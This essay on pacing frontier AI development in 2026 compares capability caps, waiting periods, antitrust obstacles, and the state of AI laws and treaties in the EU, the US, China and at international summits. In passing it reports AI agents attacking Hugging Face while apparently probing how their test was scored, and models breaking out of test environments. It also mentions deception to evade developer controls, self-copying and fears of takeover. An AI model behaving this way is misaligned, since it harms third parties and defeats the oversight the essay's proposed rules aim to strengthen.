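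Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise almost laughably small. If it took six more generations of models to get from the start of self-improvement to dangerously capable AI, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days. The wording also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. For example, using the new model to find faults in the company's training software may improve both safety and capability.

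Amodei defends such small steps with his theory of a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies often become more interested in the practice. Some practices have spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and the White House Accord includes outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic can lead this race only by also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. The history of the frameworks also suggests that companies can copy each other's exceptions as easily as their safeguards.

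The essay also outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, so the law would limit companies' development as well as require testing. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, the 60-to-90-day wait, and capability thresholds that a company could cross only after matching improvements in safety and security.

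Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every rule. These proposals make the charge of regulatory capture less convincing, because a company seeking protection would normally ask for a single national rulebook and a shield from lawsuits. Members of Congress have proposed bills, but Amodei's outline is still only a statement, at level 1.

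### What to cap

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that the main obstacle to pacing AI development is that nobody has decided what it would mean in practice, so its supporters promise benefits that may never appear and its opponents attack measures nobody has proposed.

Computing power is the most familiar candidate for a limit, and the organisers of the 2023 pause letter suggested it. But companies now improve models a great deal after pretraining, especially by training them to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that this later training turns computing power into capability at a different rate from pretraining, so two models trained with the same amount of computing power can differ widely in capability. Companies also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed cap would become weaker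 every year.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies compare the models themselves by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Suppose a model reads two words and had given the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives an average probability of 1/4, and perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. The model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

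Pachocki thinks modern AI comes mostly from training a very good predictor on a very large amount of text, so he treats the predictor's quality as a measure of AI progress. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company stay within a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. He also published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they show competitors where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage. The company gave up some secrecy, but it has not yet delayed anything because of the measure.

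Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, and oaoage summarises them in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A capability index called AECI gives quite a different picture of OpenAI's models:

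| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies not to let loss fall below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Likewise, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

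Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains or tests the model. Each company also calculates loss with its own software, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures are falling but not the figures themselves. An inspector would need a standard test on text that none of the models had seen in training.

His third and most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may earn them in ways its makers never intended, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how their test was scored. A badly chosen cap could therefore encourage the behaviour that first frightened people.

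In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much AI progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If leading companies' models behave the same way, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Still, halving the speed would be a far bigger slowdown than any company has accepted so far.

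Kaplan would rather track several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He has offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but the companies would have more to disagree about.

A waiting period avoids some of these problems because it is easy to check how many days have passed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's version in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hopes for a delay of at least a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the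 wait, a one-year delay would require companies to hold back each new AI model for nearly six months.

According to Johnson, Amodei suggests two broader ways to slow development. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could forbid them to train or deploy a more capable model until they had developed safeguards to match. Amodei prefers the second because a company could then move faster by making its models safer. He suggests letting a federal centre for AI standards decide when the safeguards are good enough.

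### Slowing down together

If Anthropic waits 60 days before using each new model and OpenAI doesn't wait, OpenAI gains two months of better research tools with every generation. The companies could solve this by agreeing to wait together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky.

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. Making the promise for safety reasons may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to a delay would have to explain why their case was different.

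A group of chatbot subscribers has already tried to use the law this way, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers would need to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of one. But the suit could still make company lawyers nervous about any private conversation about slowing down.

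Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety without legal risk. Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because "safety" covers very different activities. Two companies that compare methods for detecting a deceptive model are unlikely to get into legal trouble. But agreeing not to release a stronger model before March would limit competition, even if they had good reasons.

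The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. The answer could be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but a company would want much firmer protection before agreeing to limit the pace of AI development, partly because the department's answer does not stop customers from suing.

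OpenAI's proposal may carry less legal risk, since each company would adopt the limits individually. But if all of them announced the same limit after months of meetings, a court might well suspect an agreement. Trump's support for those meetings would not by itself protect the companies. A law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 days would avoid this risk, because the companies would be obeying the government, not making a deal with one another. It would also bind any company that preferred not to wait.

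## Have governments turned the fear into law or treaty?

A law could free AI companies from having to trust one another, because it would bind all of them at once. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws aimed partly at preventing catastrophic harm from frontier AI. These laws mostly require testing, publishing and reporting. None of them, and no treaty, limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one.

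### Laws in Europe and the American states

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
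| Main duties | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
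| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring software. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU then scrambled to adapt it to generative models. In November 2023, weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy asked their EU partners to let the developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, because they worried about holding back European companies. The final text still kept binding duties for these developers.

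Recital 110, part of the Act's statement of reasons, shows that fear of catastrophe was one motive. It lists chemical, biological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, and models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models. It also covers discrimination and disinformation, so legislators could vote for the Act without agreeing about extinction.

In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to comply. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The promise resembles the one companies made in Seoul, except that a regulator can now question their judgment.

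Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. By the definition used here, this makes the Act a potential cap as well as a source of duties. But the Commission would act against one model at a time, and the company could keep training that model's successor in California. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use that power.

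California's legislators gave similar reasons in the findings of SB 53. They wrote that advanced AI could bring catastrophic risks through misuse or malfunction, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below human extinction, which probably helped the bill pass, because legislators could support it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

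Fear of losing control also affected what companies must report. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that critical safety incidents under the state laws include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls.

SB 53 also makes a company's voluntary safety framework more binding, because California can fine a large developer for breaking it. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why within 30 days. The fines are also small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $600 million, while a violation in California would cost it at most $1 million.

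Singer and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach in *Trust but Verify*. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules and governments that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues don't think this is enough, and say that California still has to deal with recursive self-improvement. They think today's disclosure duties could make later limits possible, much as instruments that detected nuclear tests made it possible to ban some of them.

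Both California and New York came closer to a cap before settling for duties. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom expressed the fear of catastrophe himself, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people would use them. New York's legislature passed a comparable prohibition in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced it with rules close to those California did enact.

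On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, other companies will have a reason to take more care. But the case is about harm that has already happened, and such cases can take years to decide.

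### What Washington undid

The first binding American requirement on AI developers lasted less than fifteen months. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing a law or leaving a treaty takes longer and attracts more opposition.

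Trump's allies then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to CSIS, the federal government opposes state regulation because it worries that regulation would slow AI development.

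The attempt continued in Congress in a milder form. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal rules for frontier developers that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In September a Senate draft offered a similar exchange, in which the federal government would gain the power to block unsafe models and the states would lose their own AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

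### Licensing without a law

In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped a company from offering its best models, which no AI law in force had yet done. The German broadcaster DW reports that on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Anthropic responded by turning the models off for all customers.

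Officials had found weaknesses they thought could let people misuse the models. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the export controls on the company's response to those concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce".

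Ten days before this order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to let the government examine their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before release. It gave officials no authority to approve or block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Companies also have good reason to volunteer for review after seeing export controls force a competitor's models offline.

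*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. In October the administration still had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with allied governments.

Trump publicly rejects fear of the technology, but his administration has held back frontier models more forcefully than any of the governments that warned of catastrophe at Bletchley. This complicates the view that restraint must come from such fear. The administration's stated concern was misuse, and the order applied to foreigners, which suggests it feared rivals and criminals more than losing control of the technology.

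An unpublished licensing framework also does little to reassure Beijing, which cannot read it, and the president can abandon it at any time. Chinese officials could reasonably see an order aimed at foreigners as part of the AI race.

### Three bills before Congress

By the first week of December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

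| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
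| Limit on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, the regulator could require one |
| Progress by 4 December 2026 | The July version is in committee; Trahan has since revised it | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft published on 2 December, not yet introduced |

All three would count as binding limits, but only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development resources. The centre could also demand meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. But in the wording they quote, companies specify the bounds, so the strength of the limit would depend on whether the centre could reject bounds that were too loose.

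The bill would also make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. Its main weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, most other measures would begin only 18 months after signing. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, a year after the end of the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

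The sponsors give different reasons for acting. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline on 19 November. In the press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy, the only Republican among the sponsors, did not mention catastrophe. She wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" and states like Utah to remain free to set their own safeguards. Nuclear treaties also won support from people with different aims.

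The dates suggest that the alarm of 2026 changed these bills more than it started them. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. But the July version would still override state laws, and it defined catastrophic risk using California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to the text published by Trahan's office (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

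The demands grew in September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders in a letter that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter, published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked for government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits and respect for stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors proposed much of this less than three months later. Bernie Sanders went further on 23 September with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

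The AI employees' July appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, also led to a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the office of Rep. Whitesides describes as a direct response. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Like the appeal, it would help make a slowdown possible without requiring one.

Public pressure may explain the change just as well as politicians' own fear. Congressional elections took place in November, and a poll commissioned by Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues work, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Even a senator who thought the danger was exaggerated would have had a reason to sponsor a bill.

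None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, from opposite parties, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The two had been warning about AI for years, and a bill they introduced in 2025 asked officials to consider "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seemed likely to arise (text published by congress.wiki).

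A new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control it, which should help, but Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalise what his administration already does, so he may object to it least.

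Anthropic has not consistently supported strong legislation either. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it was under existing law. About six weeks later, Amodei's second essay outlined a law that would let testers block releases and internal training. He may have changed his mind after the criticism, or the company's lobbyists may have asked for what they thought Congress would accept. Lawmakers had reason to wonder which version Anthropic would support in private.

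### China's rules

In practice, the Chinese government can already stop a company from launching a chatbot. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion.

The authorities use this power mainly to control information. The measures require AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine state power. They do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they might not cover an AI that does research inside a laboratory. People who fear recursive self-improvement worry most about that kind of system.

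Catastrophic risk appears more clearly in China's voluntary guidance. A safety framework published in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator covers the risks that people lose control of AI and that AI helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving how it monitors and assesses AI risks, but does not limit what companies may develop.

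China would therefore need fewer new institutions and procedures than the United States to enforce a limit on model releases, because its regulators are already used to examining models and its companies to waiting for permission. A foreign government would still struggle to tell whether those regulators were testing for dangerous capabilities or for forbidden opinions.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

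The governments that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023 met again in Seoul in May 2024, and for a short time they moved closer to setting limits. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU described severe risks, including those from models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to develop shared thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without adequate precautions. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, took part in the talks but did not endorse this statement.

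The statement from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, omitted the thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and its hosts wanted to attract investment and spread the benefits of AI. About 60 countries, now including China, signed a text on inclusive and sustainable AI that mentioned safety but not catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President Vance warned against too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance.

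India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which was mainly about giving more people access to AI and using it for economic development. CSIS sees the same shift across these summits, from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as people had more reason to worry about the models.

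The summits suggest that Bletchley did not create a lasting shared belief among governments. Leaders who were truly frightened in 2023 should have become more frightened as the systems improved. The texts also depended on who was signing them. A declaration that 80 governments can sign will probably leave out whatever they disagree on, and many poorer countries were more afraid of missing out on AI than of losing control of it. Companies kept their Seoul pledges in their safety frameworks, but governments did not follow through on their plan to agree on thresholds.

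### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it that month. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

The convention requires governments to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But the convention does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt their national-security activities, and mostly leaves out research and development. It therefore doesn't cover much of what the builders of frontier AI fear. China did not take part in the negotiations, so even full ratification would do little about the race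 between the United States and China.

### Calls at the United Nations and in Paris

Fear of catastrophe returned to international diplomacy in September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes three days at the opening of the General Assembly. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned after the attack on Hugging Face that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

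Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. He welcomed these calls but wanted governments to go much further, with licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also wanted every country to shut out companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. This could give countries without frontier companies some influence, since a developer that ignored their requirements would lose customers there.

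Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French government had moved back towards safety less than two years after hosting a summit that played it down, but with far fewer partners.

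Two weeks later Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them to meet the deadline, and a secretary-general can't compel governments to act. A UN body with the power to punish violations would also face the problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because five countries, including the United States and China, can veto Security Council action.

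Trump's refusal does not rule out a narrower agreement. His government was preparing the dialogue and incident channel with Beijing that same week, so he seems to object to global governance more than to AI agreements in general. The 1963 test ban began with three governments, and more than 100 others signed it later. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could spread the same way, and would be worth much more than a declaration by 80 countries that leaves both free to race.

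### Where each instrument stands

The table uses the five levels of commitment, where 4 is a binding duty and 5 a binding cap.

| Instrument | Date | Level | Catastrophic AI risk a stated concern? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | 4, with a power over public releases that works like 5 | No, mainly content | In force |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | 4 | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
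| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 1 | Yes | No limit followed |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 1 | Yes | Shared thresholds missing from the Paris summit text |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | 4, with a power to withdraw models at 5 | Yes | In force |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 4, for those that ratify it | No, mainly human rights | Open for ratification |
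| Paris and New Delhi summit texts | February 2025 and February 2026 | 1 | Hardly | Not binding |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 4 | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 4 | Yes | Starts in January 2027 |
| US order on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | 5, for two models | Misuse and security | Lifted after about two and a half weeks |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | 2 | Only "risks and benefits" | Agreed |
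| White House Accord | September 2026 | 3 | Safety controls, no limit on capability | Companies must hire auditors by 31 December |
| Declaration by 22 countries at the UN | September 2026 | 1 | Yes, loss of control | Not binding |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 3 | Serious incidents | No deadlines |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | 2026 | 5, if passed | Yes | None has become law |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the accord's December deadline and further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Even the voluntary pledges now have deadlines, which the 2023 commitments mostly lacked.

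Three and a half years have passed since the extinction statement of May 2023. The first nuclear treaty on Millionshchikov's list came eight years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and eighteen years after the Franck Report. If AI followed those lags, the first binding cap would arrive in 2031 or 2041.

A more useful comparison is with what governments had done by the same point. Three and a half years after the Franck Report, at the end of 1948, international control had failed and the Soviet Union was months from its first bomb. AI governance has gone better, since developers already have legal duties in Europe and California. Three and a half years after the manifesto, in January 1959, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons and were negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. The United States and China have not stopped anything comparable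 or begun to negotiate a limit on AI capabilities.
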